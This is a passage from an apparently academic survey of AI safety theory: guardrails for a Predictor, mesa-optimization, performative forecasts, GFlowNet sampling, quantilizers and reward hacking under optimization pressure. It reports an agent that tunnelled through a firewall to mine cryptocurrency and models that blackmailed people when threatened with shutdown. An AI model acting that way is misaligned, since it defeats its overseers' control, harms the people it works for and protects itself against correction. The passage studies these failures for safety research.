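The closest evidence comes from training language models on human preferences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a model that uses diagnostics of the training process to predict later reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The model's ROC-AUC is 0.82, meaning it gives a case of later hacking a higher risk score than a harmless case 82% of the time. So measurements taken during training can contain information about later misbehaviour.

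An association of this strength is far too weak to cancel an exponent of 72. If the scores for harmless cases and cases of later hacking followed normal curves of equal width, a score that only one harmless case in 1,000 exceeds would be about 24 times as likely in a case of later hacking, which corresponds to an exponent of 3.2. The association could matter if shared flaws had already made dangerous Predictors common. But the result may not carry over to a Predictor, because preference training rewards a model for how people respond to its answers, and consequence-invariant training rules out such rewards.

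### Isolated mistakes and long deployments

The argument for a small R applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones. If a single ordinary misjudgment were enough to cause the harm, the chatbot calculation would give 1% instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. LawZero's safety case excludes one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of larger agents built on the Predictor. The argument therefore doesn't cover errors caused by limited data or compute unless they combine to produce H.

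The theorem does not show that an internal score tracks posterior weight, because a Predictor could misjudge most difficult scientific questions and still not be dangerous in the paper's sense. For example, a Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is consequence-invariant and probably harmless, but useless. The argument for accuracy depends on the separate assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment.

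Even with the exact posterior, the guardrail could let small increases in risk add up, because it evaluates one release at a time. Suppose the probability of H starts at one in a million and each of 100 releases raises its log-odds by 0.1. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 10 and the probability reaches about 2%. Bengio and colleagues assume that the accumulated risk stays acceptably small, and they say designers must check this assumption for each deployment. One option they mention is to set a risk budget for the whole deployment and divide it among the releases.

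Current language-model agents give some reason to doubt that this will be easy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested guardrails that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions before it takes them. Across seven language models and two test environments, giving the forecasts a larger role did not steadily improve safety, and it could reduce how many tasks the agents completed. Forecasts of safety became much worse over longer horizons, where small risks have the most time to accumulate. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the forecasts were corrupted, so the agents were apparently not relying on what the forecasts contained. These guardrails did not use a network trained towards a Bayesian posterior, and a more accurate forecaster might do better. But safety violations continued when the forecasts had passed a local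 check, so better forecasts alone may not be enough.

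## Whether ranking hypotheses by a learned score is having a goal

The safety bound for partly trained Predictors applies whether harm comes from a goal or from ordinary error, but the two need different remedies. When a network's score ignores base rates, the resulting errors are unrelated to their consequences, and training on better-chosen queries will correct them. The errors of a network that favours certain outcomes in the world will tend to bring those outcomes about, and may occur in situations that nobody thought to train on. Whether an internal score amounts to a goal depends on the definition of a goal, and researchers have proposed several.

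### Optimizers and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of candidates ("possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar") for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends only on its inner workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer carried out a search.

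Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The training algorithm chooses among networks by the base objective, which programmers write, such as a low loss. The network chooses among its own candidates by the mesa-objective, which is whatever working criterion training happened to find.

An inference network that searches over hypotheses and ranks them by an explicit score meets this definition. The hypotheses are the candidates, the internal score is the mesa-objective, and the scoring loss is the base objective. Hypotheses aren't plans or policies, so they have to fall under the definition's "or similar", but the mechanism is the same. A network that maps "wet grass" directly to 0.6, without searching, is not an optimizer. The label therefore applies only to inference networks that search internally,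 and so far the evidence for internal search comes only from game-playing networks.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may instead learn to reach red things, and it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong object in a maze with blue doors. The likelihood score in the three-fault example is also pseudo-aligned, since it matches the posterior only when the base rates are equal.

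Calling the score a mesa-objective does not show that it is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. A search over hypotheses also differs from a search over plans in that it selects something to believe rather than something to do.

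### Four systems that rank candidates

A chess program has an evaluator that scores positions and a search that picks the move leading to the highest-scoring one. The evaluator alone is not an optimizer, because it only returns a number.

The spam filter weighs explanations of a message: a friend wrote it, a company sent it to thousands of people, or a thief is using the friend's account. It then outputs the probability that the message is spam.

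The security monitor ranks explanations of odd entries in a server's logs, and its score favours hypotheses that need less computation. Suppose a faulty disk and a skilled intruder have equal posterior weight, but predicting the intruder's actions takes much more computation, so the score deducts 3 nats from the intruder hypothesis. The odds of an intruder fall from even to about 1 to 20, and the monitor reports a probability of 4.7% instead of 50%.

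Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such shortcuts. If training builds an easily computed proxy into the mesa-objective, the network has more computation left for its search. They compare this to the aversion to pain that evolution gave children. Without that aversion, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A training penalty on computing time would make networks less likely to search at all, but any that still searched would be more likely to use easily computed proxies.

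Someone who saw only the monitor's reports might conclude that it wants intruders to succeed. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for what a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and define it as the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Every system has one, though it may be as trivial as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly. The monitor helps skilled intruders only because they are hard to model. If disks were harder to model than intruders, it would overrate the intruder hypothesis.

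The bank forecaster publishes a probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If the published probability is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

These examples also show the difference between selection and control. Selection means comparing candidates and keeping the best, while control means pushing something outside the system towards a particular state. The spam filter only selects explanations, a thermostat only controls a room's temperature, and the chess program selects moves in order to control the game. The definition of an optimizer covers selection, but the danger people usually associate with goals comes from control.

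### Systems that would adapt to different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal definition of an agent that is closer to the idea of control. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They also derive an algorithm for finding agents in empirical data.

Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won. A program with a fixed evaluator would keep protecting its pieces, while one retrained under the new rules would give them away. The program is therefore an agent in this sense only if retraining counts as adapting. It makes sense to count retraining for learned goals, because a network's tendencies come from training.

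Suppose an email provider stops hiding flagged messages and displays them at the top of the inbox. Training a spam filter on a fixed set of labelled messages would still produce the same filter, but a filter trained to minimize users' complaints would learn to flag the messages people want to see. Only the second filter is an agent by this definition, even if both start out ranking explanations the same way.

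Consequence-invariant training is meant to put the Predictor in the position of the first filter. But when a predictor forecasts its own effects, this test has to discount any change in its answers that accuracy alone explains. For example, if depositors stopped reading the bank forecasts, the correct answer to "How likely is failure if the forecaster publishes 0.99?" would fall from 0.99 to something much lower. An accurate network's answer would fall too, even though the network has no preferences.

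The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. It suggests reducing the danger from agents by limiting what they know, what they can do or how far ahead they can plan. The chess program has a goal but can act only on the board. The bank forecaster can only publish a number, but that number can ruin a bank, so restricting actions does not always remove the danger.

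### Implicit agency

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour that designers did not explicitly specify. Agency is explicit when the drive is visible in the design, as in the chess program's pursuit of victory or a program that keeps prompting a model until a task is done.

LawZero argues that language models acquire implicit agency first by learning to imitate text by people who have goals, and then through reinforcement learning, which trains them to act more like coherent agents. Its evidence includes a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of the company's AI agents had opened a connection through the firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models with control of a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown.

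LawZero acknowledges that such studies tend to find signs of implicit agency without establishing its cause, and that some of the setups were contrived. The models in these studies could take actions and had gone through the kinds of training that LawZero blames. The studies are some evidence that such training can produce unintended goals, but not that training with a proper scoring loss on fixed data would produce them.

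The definition also doesn't settle which behaviour is goal-directed. The security monitor's preference for hypotheses that take little compute is certainly implicit, because its designers never specified it. Whether that preference is agency depends on whether the monitor aims at anything, which was the original question.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes both perception and action as kinds of Bayesian inference. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use it to define agency in AI systems. An agent's beliefs are its posterior over the hidden state of the world. Its desires are a prior that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It chooses actions that it expects to lead to those observations or reduce its uncertainty.

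Suppose a rat believes that cheese lies to the left with probability 0.8 and to the right with probability 0.2, and that the other side gives a shock. A prior of 0.9 on cheese and 0.1 on a shock represents its desires. In a simplified version that ignores the value of information, the rat starts with equal weight on both actions and multiplies each by how well its expected results match this prior:

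left: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
right: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

It infers that it will go left with probability 0.74 and acts on this. The calculation has the form of Bayes' rule, but the 0.9 is not an estimate of how often cheese appears.

Ranking hypotheses by a learned score seriously challenges the idea that inference is safe because it is not action. A score that looks like prior times likelihood could contain a preference, and if the system carries out its top-ranked hypothesis about its own behaviour, then by ranking hypotheses it chooses what to do. However, Wilson and colleagues keep beliefs and desires separate, so on their account an inference network with no preferred observations is not an agent. They note that some theorists merge the two into a single class of expectations. On that view it is harder to say where inference ends and agency begins.

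Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the largest amount of information that a system's choice of action can carry about its next observation. In their version of the maze, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a cue reveals where it is, and an agent that enters an arm cannot leave. At the start, the agent has three actions, but left and right look the same in advance, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. Inside an arm, its empowerment is 0 bits because every action gives the same result. After the cue, it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

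Empowerment measures possible control, which a system can have without wanting anything. If the bank forecaster can publish either 0.05 or 0.99, and the observation is what happens to the bank, the forecaster's empowerment is about 0.82 bits whether or not it has a preference about the outcome.

The two camps may also describe information-gathering differently. In active inference, going to look at the cue is already an agent's action. Bengio and colleagues (2026) would let the system around the Predictor search databases or run simulations, as long as this reduces error on the current query and the results enter the Predictor only as evidence. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether it lowers the training objective, not by its effects in the world. They warn that training the Predictor itself through such interaction, with feedback from what happens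 next, would bring back the pressure their design tries to remove.

The table applies each account to the four systems.

| Account | Chess program | Spam filter with fixed labels | Security monitor | Bank forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | If it searches | If it searches | If it searches |
| Control of something outside | Yes, the game | No | No | Influence, but not necessarily control |
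| Agent, for Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if retraining counts | No | No, if its data are fixed | Only if training rewards its effects |
| Ability to change the world for a goal, for Bengio and colleagues | Yes, but only on the board | No | No, it favours hypotheses, not outcomes | Only if it favours an outcome |
| Implicit agency, for LawZero | No, its designers chose the goal | No | No, unless the bias serves an aim | Only if an unspecified goal guides it |
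| Agent, for Wilson and colleagues | Yes, if it treats winning as a preference | No | No | Only if preferences guide what it publishes |

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Performative prediction means making forecasts that influence the events they are about. Such a forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after its release. If f(q) is the probability that the bank fails after the forecaster publishes q, then a self-consistent forecast satisfies q = f(q). The bank example has two such forecasts, 0.05 and 0.99. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer either.

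Training on what happens after release would still favour publishing 0.99 over 0.05. The expected logarithmic loss is 0.056 nats for 0.99 and 0.199 nats for 0.05, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict. A network rewarded for accuracy after release would learn to cause the panic, even though its training signal includes no preference for failed banks. Consequence-invariant training excludes this signal.

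Bengio and colleagues handle the remaining ambiguity by treating a released forecast as an intervention. The Predictor's estimate Q and the released forecast Q̃ are different variables. The Predictor answers questions of the form

Q(the bank fails | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where x is the background information and "do" means that someone sets the released value to q. For each q there is one right answer, f(q). The intervention may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. If people simply learned that a careful forecaster had published 0.99, they might infer that the bank was already in trouble. Setting the value to 0.99 gives no such evidence.

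A question that doesn't specify which number the system will release also has one correct answer, but publishing that answer may make it inaccurate. If the system has a 30% chance of releasing 0.99 and a 70% chance of releasing 0.05, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.33. Publishing 0.33 would keep depositors calm, and the true probability would then be 0.05.

The Scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, chooses what to release. It looks for a value q that equals the Predictor's estimate after q is released. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm, and here it would publish 0.05.

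There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose a central bank rescues the bank whenever the published probability of failure is 0.5 or more, so the bank fails with probability 0.1 after such a forecast and 0.8 otherwise. The Scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which is just under 0.5 and about 0.3 below the actual probability of failure.

This design moves the choice between outcomes out of the network and into code that people can inspect. The Scaffold does favour the bank's survival, but its agency is explicit.

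Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking instead about a world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. This avoids self-fulfilling answers, but the answer may be wrong about the real world. For example, if a shaky bank would fail with probability 0.6 without a forecast, publishing that figure could start a run that makes failure nearly certain.

### From favouring hypotheses to favouring outcomes

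The worry that a criterion for ranking hypotheses could turn into a preference about the world needs several premises. To begin with, the network must search by an explicit score. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied tasks encourage this. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a different policy, and training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend. Building a network that performs x bits of search on each task costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all the tasks. Each task then receives

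(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f(x) = x², the best choice is x = N/2, as long as training can reach it. More varied tasks therefore favour more internal search, and a Predictor meant to answer questions about anything has very varied tasks. But the model makes many simplifying assumptions, and Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building search into the system by hand reduces the benefit of learning to search. The Explainer's proposals might have this effect.

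Some of the hypotheses must also be about future outcomes and agents that pursue them, which is true of the Predictor by design. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model had a high posterior probability, the predicted harm would rise and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works for the exact posterior, but a learned score might give the malicious-agent hypothesis too little weight.

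The next premise is that the score departs from posterior weight in a way that depends on outcomes, for instance by overrating hypotheses in which things turn out well. A network could learn wishful thinking from human writing. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network that models people may reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. Recording statements as claims is meant to keep the network from learning wishful thinking, since a person's hopes can explain why they said that a cure works. The loss also penalizes misplaced optimism, but only on queries sampled during training.

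Even with this fault, a network would only be overoptimistic. It might give the bank a 2% chance of failing instead of 5%, but it would do the same for a bank whose depositors never read its forecasts. To favour outcomes in the sense that matters for safety, the score has to affect what happens, which it can do when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a network had to find a self-consistent forecast by itself and scored the calm and panic scenarios almost equally. If it always chose the highest score, a bias of 0.1 nats towards the calm scenario would determine its forecast every time, and therefore whether the bank survived.

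Proponents reply that the Predictor never makes this choice, because the Scaffold queries it about each possible release separately. This removes the most direct way for the Predictor to influence what is released, but errors in its estimates of harm can still affect what the Scaffold releases. The Scaffold's consistency check catches some of these errors. If the Predictor wrongly estimated a 2% chance of failure after the release of 0.99, the two numbers would be inconsistent and the Scaffold would reject 0.99.

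Finally, the score must favour the outcome coherently enough to steer towards it. Bengio and colleagues answer that no training signal rewards such steering and that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. The lack of memory only partly prevents steering, because a query can describe the current situation. In their example of the moving marker, a forecaster needs to know only the marker's position to push it towards a target.

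A flaw in a shared score could produce many related errors even if the network were never rewarded for their effects. But those errors would steer the marker to its target only if they also reversed direction when needed, since a fixed bias towards "right", for instance, would push the marker past the target. Errors that reverse in this way are much more specific than errors that share a cause, and nobody appears to have found them in a network trained only towards a posterior on fixed data.

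The first two premises are plausible for a highly capable Predictor. The step from wishful estimates to steering is much weaker, at least if the training and release rules work as intended. If training also used feedback from deployment, it could reward every part of that step.

### An observation that would distinguish them

Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be detected statistically, when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. This test can't distinguish a wrong score from a goal. For example, the security monitor might let hundreds of skilled intruders through in a row simply because modelling them takes a lot of computation.

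A better test changes the effects of an answer while keeping the correct answer the same. Suppose researchers ask a network whether a water sample taken yesterday contained bacteria, and they can compute the exact posterior, which is 0.60. The network's answer cannot change what was in the sample. In one version of the query, nobody will read the answer. In another, a higher answer makes operators more likely to close the water plant. In a third, a higher answer makes them less likely to close it. The invented results below show what different networks might do.

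| Effect of the answer | Exact posterior | Network with a wrong score | Network that favours keeping the plant open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Higher answer makes closure more likely | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Higher answer makes closure less likely | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The second version alone would not distinguish the two faulty networks. The reversal does, because it changes the direction of an error caused by a preference for an open plant but not of one caused by a fault in weighing the evidence.

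Researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations. The word "closure" might lower a network's estimates just because of how people use it in writing, so both versions should contain the same words as far as possible. The effect should also persist when the answer influences the outcome by a different route, such as through the plant's funding instead of the operators. A network that favours an outcome should adjust to the new route, while one that has only learned to react to one kind of wording probably would not.

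The formal version of consequence-invariance uses a similar idea, requiring a Predictor to treat equivalent futures alike. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a specification rather than a practical test, because finding a violation requires a symmetry of the world that moves the relevant events. The water test avoids this difficulty because its case is simple enough for researchers to write the reversal themselves.

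A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a network might favour only outcomes that the test left out, or respond to effects only when it could work them out without being told. Researchers could then change the network's internal representation of what an answer would cause, as they did with the Sokoban players. If the hypotheses' scores changed although the evidence had not, that would suggest a preference about outcomes. If the scores changed only with properties such as length or the amount of computation needed, a wrong score would be the better explanation.

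## Sampling hypotheses in proportion to a score instead of maximizing it

A network can limit the damage from a faulty score by sampling each hypothesis with probability proportional to its score, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one. A small error in the score then changes how often a hypothesis is drawn, whereas the same error might make a maximizer choose a different hypothesis. GFlowNets, which the 2025 Scientist AI paper suggests for its world model, learn to sample this way.

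### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

A GFlowNet builds an object one step at a time. Each unfinished object is a state, and each step moves to another state, for example by adding a statement to a theory. Several routes often lead to the same object, because the network can add the same statements in different orders.

*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares the process to water flowing through pipes. Water enters at the empty object, divides at each state and leaves at the finished objects. If no water leaks and each finished object x receives an amount equal to its reward R(x), a drop ends up at x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total flow.

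Suppose rain, the sprinkler or both could have wet the lawn, with weights of 3 for rain alone, 1 for the sprinkler alone and 2 for both, so Z = 6. The network can reach "both" by starting with either cause, and half of the flow into "both" takes each route. The state "rain" then carries 3 + 1 = 4 units and the state "sprinkler" carries 1 + 1 = 2. The network should therefore start with rain two thirds of the time. From "rain", it should stop with probability 3/4 and add the sprinkler with probability 1/4.

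In a realistic problem there are far too many states to add up the flows, so the network learns three things: a forward policy P_F, which gives the probability of each next step, a backward policy P_B, which gives the probability of each possible previous state, and an estimate of Z. For a route τ from the empty object s₀ to a finished object sₙ = x, the trajectory balance loss is

L(τ) = ( ln [Z Π P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁)] − ln [R(x) Π P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)] )²,

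where the products run over the steps of the route. For the route to "both" through rain, the first bracket is 6 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1 and the second is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the loss is zero. If the network added the sprinkler half the time, the first bracket would be 2 and the loss (ln 2)² = 0.48.

If the loss is zero on every route, the two brackets are equal. Summing over all routes to x, one bracket gives Z times the probability of generating x, and the other gives R(x), because the backward probabilities of those routes add up to 1. The network therefore samples x with probability R(x)/Z. When each object has only one route, the backward probabilities are all 1 and the formula becomes the simple squared loss from the discussion of proper scoring.

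Older GFlowNet losses compare the flows at neighbouring states. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), they need many updates to carry an error in a finished object's reward back to the early steps. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness also samples in proportion to reward, but only if each object can be built by only one route. In the lawn example, it would count "both" twice, once for each route, and give it a probability of 4/8 instead of 2/6.

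### The safety case for sampling

Bengio and colleagues contrast reward maximization, which can end with any one of several good solutions, with reward matching, which aims to find them all. They warn that when a world model is overconfident, a search for good policies can turn up "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

Suppose the most probable theory has a posterior probability of 0.55 and predicts that an action is harmless, while its only rival has 0.45 and predicts harm. A system that considers only the most probable theory misses the danger. If it instead samples ten theories independently from the posterior, the chance that none of them predicts harm is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%.

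Sampling is also less sensitive to small errors than maximizing. If every log score is within δ nats of its correct value, every sampling probability is within a factor of e^(2δ) of its correct value, because the hypothesis's own weight and the total can each be off by a factor of e^δ. For δ = 0.1, the error is at most 22%. In the two-theory example, overrating the harmful theory by 0.21 nats would reverse a maximizer's choice, but would raise a sampler's probability of choosing that theory only from 0.45 to 0.50.

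The error in the three-fault example is much larger. The faulty score is the likelihood alone, and the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.804, 0.161 and 0.036.

| Rule | How often it picks A, B and C | Average true probability of the fault picked |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the true posterior weight | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.80 |
| Sample from the true posterior | 80%, 16%, 4% | 0.67 |
| Pick at random | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 |
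| Sample by the faulty score | 14%, 29%, 57% | 0.18 |
| Maximize the faulty score | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.036 |

With the faulty score, sampling does five times as well as maximizing, but worse than ignoring the score. Maximizing does better than sampling on this measure when the score is correct, but the measure doesn't account for how well a method represents uncertainty, which is the reason to sample from a correct posterior.

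Raising the score to a power λ before sampling can also turn a sampler into a maximizer. At λ = 1, it picks hypotheses in proportion to the score, and larger values concentrate the draws on the top scorer. Physicists would call 1/λ the temperature. On the three-fault query, the average true probability of the sampled hypotheses falls from 0.18 at λ = 1 to 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.046 at λ = 4.

Bengio and colleagues say that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, which they present as useful for finding good explanations at run time. They also acknowledge that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization. To address this, they propose asking about hypothetical worlds that the AI cannot influence and putting a guardrail on the output.

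### When a sampler does worse

Suppose one good hypothesis competes with a million poor ones. Each poor one should score 20 nats below the good one, but the network scores it only 10 nats below. A maximizer still finds the good hypothesis, because the network still ranks it first.

The sampler fails because it draws mostly poor hypotheses. With the correct scores, their total weight relative to the good one would be 10⁶ × e⁻²⁰ = 0.002, and the sampler would almost never draw them. The actual scores raise that weight to 10⁶ × e⁻¹⁰ = 45, so poor hypotheses get 98% of the draws and would dominate any answer that averages over them. Setting λ = 2 would correct this error exactly but make the three-fault error worse, so choosing the right temperature requires knowing what kind of error the score makes.

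Sampling doesn't help much against rare large errors. If 1,000 hypotheses are equally good and one of them scores 10 nats too high, a maximizer always picks that one and a sampler picks it 96% of the time.

### GFlowNets with imperfect rewards

A GFlowNet trained on the correct reward may still sample from the wrong distribution. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) reports that GFlowNets in practice fit their target imperfectly and sample low-reward objects too often, the same kind of error as in the example of the million poor hypotheses.

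*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) examines whether a small loss guarantees that sampling probabilities are close to their targets. If the two logarithms in the trajectory balance loss differ by at most ε on every route, each sampling probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of its target. A low average loss does not guarantee this, as with the network that almost never generated "sprinkler". The paper therefore also analyzes training in which the choice of routes stays fixed or changes in a controlled way.

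The reward may be wrong, for instance when a second network estimates the likelihoods. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives bounds on how far random noise in the reward shifts the samples, and suggests rescaling rewards or setting a minimum. Noise of a fixed size matters most where the reward is small. Adding 0.001 to a weight that should be 0.0001 makes it eleven times as large as it should be. The bounds apply only to independent noise, so they don't cover systematic errors such as those from a score that leaves out the base rates.

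*Beyond the Proxy* (2025) trains a GFlowNet offline, from existing data, without a proxy model of the reward. It learns a score for individual steps, but uses it only to prune steps and to choose which routes to train on. Among the objects that survive pruning, the target distribution stays exactly proportional to the original reward. A mistake in the learned score can therefore eliminate a good object, but it doesn't change the relative weights of those that remain.

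No published experiment seems to compare a GFlowNet with a maximizer on the same faulty score for hypotheses and measure both against an exact posterior. The evidence comparing the two rules therefore comes from calculations like those above and from related experiments with language models.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how strongly a score can influence a choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other share q.

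This rule makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times when sampling from the top 10% and 100 times when sampling from the top 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

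The same rule can select hypotheses. In the earlier example, the candidates' true values and score errors both have a standard deviation of 1, except that one candidate in 1,000 scores 10 units too high.

| Share from which the quantilizer picks | Chance of a candidate with the large error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
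| Top 0.1% | over 99% | 0.03 |

The first three rows match the cost bound exactly because the badly overrated candidates are nearly always in the top 1%. When the selection is narrowed to the top 0.1%, it contains only these candidates, and the score no longer helps.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution, which has to make bad candidates rare and good ones reasonably common. If the best theory has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that imitating the base distribution tends to be better otherwise.

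Taylor shows that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Repetition weakens the bound when the harm comes from a particular sequence of choices. If a search builds a theory in ten steps and picks each step from the top 10%, a theory can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as it is under the base distribution.

### Penalties for leaving a base distribution

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p₀ be the base distribution, s(h) the score and β the strength of the penalty. The aim is to find the distribution p that maximizes

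(average of s under p) − β KL(p ‖ p₀),

and the solution is p(h) ∝ p₀(h) e^(s(h)/β). This is sampling again, with β as the temperature. If p₀ is the prior, s is the log likelihood and β = 1, the solution is exactly the Bayesian posterior. In the three-fault example, a network that scored faults by likelihood alone would give the right answer if its base distribution contained the base rates.

Whether such a penalty controls errors depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as the true value V plus an error X. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty while its true value is no better than the base policy's.

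The proof uses a policy that shifts a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² in the base distribution, and the policy raises this to 10/t, which increases the average score by at least 10. At t = 1 million, the policy leaves 99.999% of the base distribution unchanged, and its divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.00015 nats. If the score instead exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

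By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the average true value arbitrarily large. They find the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for a rule that keeps only candidates above a threshold.

Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that current reward models give light-tailed scores, which is the safer case. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. Searching for unusual inputs with very high scores did not help a policy much. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues expect the errors to depend on the true value in practice.

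They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but an error of 10 nats is bounded and still made a sampler choose the same bad hypothesis from among 1,000 almost every time. The theorems describe the limit, while a real search may fail long before that or stop before the problem appears.

### Soft selection and pessimism

Soft best-of-n picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

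Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how strongly such rules should favor high scores. They prove that for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it also allows the true reward to rise steadily. When the true reward has a peak, their algorithm HedgeTune finds the selection strength that reaches it, using a sample of candidates with both learned and true scores.

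One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with a score that was misleading only for the top 5%. For about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with a tuned λ got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Another test used learned reward models with 44 million parameters on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses each. Where best-of-n overoptimized, tuned soft selection reached the peak reward without the later decline. Where the learned score was always at odds with the true one, the best λ was zero.

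*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* takes a different route, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call pessimism. Let ε² be the score's average squared error over the base distribution. For a selection rule that changes the base distribution p₀ into p, the average error of the selected response is at most

√(C ε²), where C is the average of p/p₀ under p.

C measures how concentrated the selection is. It is 1/q for a quantilizer and at most N for best-of-N. If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound for best-of-100 is 0.1, but the bound for best-of-10,000 is 1, which spans the whole scale and is therefore useless. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss itself can grow in proportion to √N in bad cases of best-of-N.

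Their method penalizes C directly, using the chi-squared divergence. It ignores every candidate below a cutoff and weights the others by how far their scores exceed it, so the weights grow linearly with the score rather than exponentially. For any fixed penalty strength, the guarantee holds however many candidates the system draws. With the right strength, the guarantee is also the best possible up to a constant factor, but that strength depends on the size of the score's errors, which developers may not know.

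Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N and pessimism on maths and science problems, with 8,192 candidates per problem. On grade-school maths, with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% compared with no selection, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best penalty strength for each comparison.

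To see how sampling in proportion to a score differs from maximizing it, suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that each candidate's true value equals its score, except that the top 5% of scores are mistakes with a true value of 0.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true value | Stronger setting | Average true value |
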